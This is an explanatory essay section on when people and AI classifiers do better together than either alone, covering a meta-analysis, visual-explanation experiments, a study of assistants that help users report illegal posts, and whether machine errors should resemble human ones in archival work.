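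| Comparison | Average effect ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, on tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

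People usually performed better with a machine's help than without it, but on average the measured performance of the two together was worse than that of the better one alone. The results varied greatly, and hardly any of that variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the result in any particular workplace.

Knowing whether the person or the machine was better alone is more informative. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the machine was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, which was less than the machine alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analyzed. Vaccaro and colleagues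 suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on themselves.

Simple arithmetic may also explain part of it. Suppose there are two labels, the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the items, and the machine will be right in six out of seven of those cases. Even a person who is fairly good at judging disagreements will then do harm if she often overrules the machine. If the accuracies are reversed, she will be right in six out of seven disagreements and can safely keep her own answer unless she is quite unsure of it.

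The analysis found no significant effect of showing explanations or the machine's confidence. Confidence scores had a large benefit in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but there a program gave each score its proper weight, whereas in these experiments people had to do so themselves. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between people and machines in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to count as evidence of a gain.

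The experiments in the analysis date from before mid-2023, so they do not measure the effects of working with current models. If machines have since become more accurate than people on more tasks, more workplaces will resemble the experiments in which adding a person lowered accuracy.

### Explanations that helped people reject wrong answers

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, report a more encouraging result for images. Their classifiers find the 50 training images that most resemble the new picture as a whole. They then divide each picture into a grid of 49 patches, rank the 50 images again by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and choose the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five of these images, with the matching patches marked. Unlike many explanations, this one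 shows the comparisons that determined the answer.

Comparing patches can also prevent errors. A classifier that compared whole images mistook an ibex in front of a blue sky for a parachute, because the sky looked like the sky in parachute photographs. One of the patch-matching classifiers mostly compared parts of the animal and labelled the image correctly.

About 60 people tested each kind of explanation on ImageNet photographs, and another 60 on birds. They saw the machine's label and confidence and said whether the label was right. Half of the labels were wrong. The paper's appendix gives the results separately for right and wrong labels, so we can estimate how people would do at each classifier's normal error rate. The table gives these estimates for the birds, assuming that people would behave the same way at those error rates.

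| Explanation | Correct judgments, machine wrong | Correct judgments, machine right | Estimate at the normal error rate | Accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 89.8% | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| Similar training images | 33.2% | 96.3% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Matching patches, first method | 50.3% | 84.9% | 79.7% | 85.0% |
| Matching patches, second method | 53.5% | 86.0% | 80.6% | 83.3% |

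The patches helped people reject wrong labels for birds, but also led them to reject more right ones. At the normal error rate, people who saw the patches would have done worse than if they had accepted every label, and only those who saw ordinary similar images would have done slightly better. On the ImageNet photographs, people without any explanation rejected the most wrong labels, 70% compared with 56–63% for the others. Estimated accuracy on ImageNet at the normal error rate is about 88% for every group, roughly five points better than accepting every label, so people helped there but the type of explanation hardly mattered. The comparison is not exact, because each classifier made different errors and expressed its confidence differently.

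Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless report complementarity on both collections when the machine decided the cases on which it was most confident and left the rest to people. This sensible division of work probably accounts for more of the gain than the explanations do. But the "human alone" in their comparison was not unaided, because that person saw the machine's label while judging every picture. People also only had to accept or reject a label, so they could reject the wrong name for a bird without supplying the right one.

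### Arguments for and against each answer

A machine can also show a person the case for several answers without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a study of how people report illegal posts on social media. European Union law requires platforms to let users report such posts, and users must say which law the post breaks. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany read a simulated feed with two illegal posts and chose a legal category for each. A third had no help, a third saw one suggested category with a short justification, and a third saw arguments for and against several categories.

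Everyone with an assistant received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on the other. The arguments for and against were misleading too, because the ones for the wrong category were stronger.

| | One justified suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the assistant was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the assistant was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

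The arguments greatly improved accuracy when the assistant was wrong. When it was right, the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. If the percentages held at other error rates, the arguments would give higher overall accuracy than the single suggestion whenever the assistant was wrong more than about 14% of the time. With an assistant that was 95% accurate, the single suggestion would be faster and give accuracy about three percentage points higher.

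This experiment compared two ways of presenting the machine's help, so it doesn't show that a person with either kind of help does better than both a person alone and a machine alone. It was also a controlled experiment with two relevant decisions per person, not a trial on a working platform. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that their interface offered a limited choice of laws, which may have made the task easier than real reporting.

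### Whether machines should err like people

People were also much more likely to follow a wrong suggestion from the assistant when it was a law close to the right one than when it was an irrelevant one. If a classifier learns to confuse the same things that people confuse, its mistakes will tend to become more plausible, and a person checking its answers will probably miss more of them.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a machine's advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible. They note that researchers building models of human vision want the opposite. Some evidence suggests that people recognise the value of an adviser that differs from them. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on the subject, reports that people notice and use a machine's advice more when it complements their own expertise, though they don't always trust the machine more.

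People can supervise a machine better if they know where it will fail, which is the argument for human-like errors. But errors can be predictable without being human-like, as the machine's errors on pictures 9 and 10 were in the earlier example of ten pictures. Joint accuracy is highest when the machine's errors differ from people's and are easy to recognise. Human-like errors fall on pages that archivists find hard, so even an archivist who expects them may be unable to correct them.

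Human-like errors are preferable where nobody checks the machine's answers. A letter misfiled under a similar type of document is easier to find later than one misfiled under maps. Liu and colleagues suggest that a machine that erred more like a person could also be a valuable check on other machines, even if it were less accurate, because current classifiers make such similar errors.

An archive choosing between two equally accurate classifiers therefore has to consider how its staff will use them, as well as each classifier's kappa with the staff. If archivists label every page before they see the machine's answer, the classifier with the lower kappa will usually be the better choice. If they only look over the machine's answers, the archive needs to run the joint test with both classifiers, because a low kappa is of little use if the staff accept the machine's errors.
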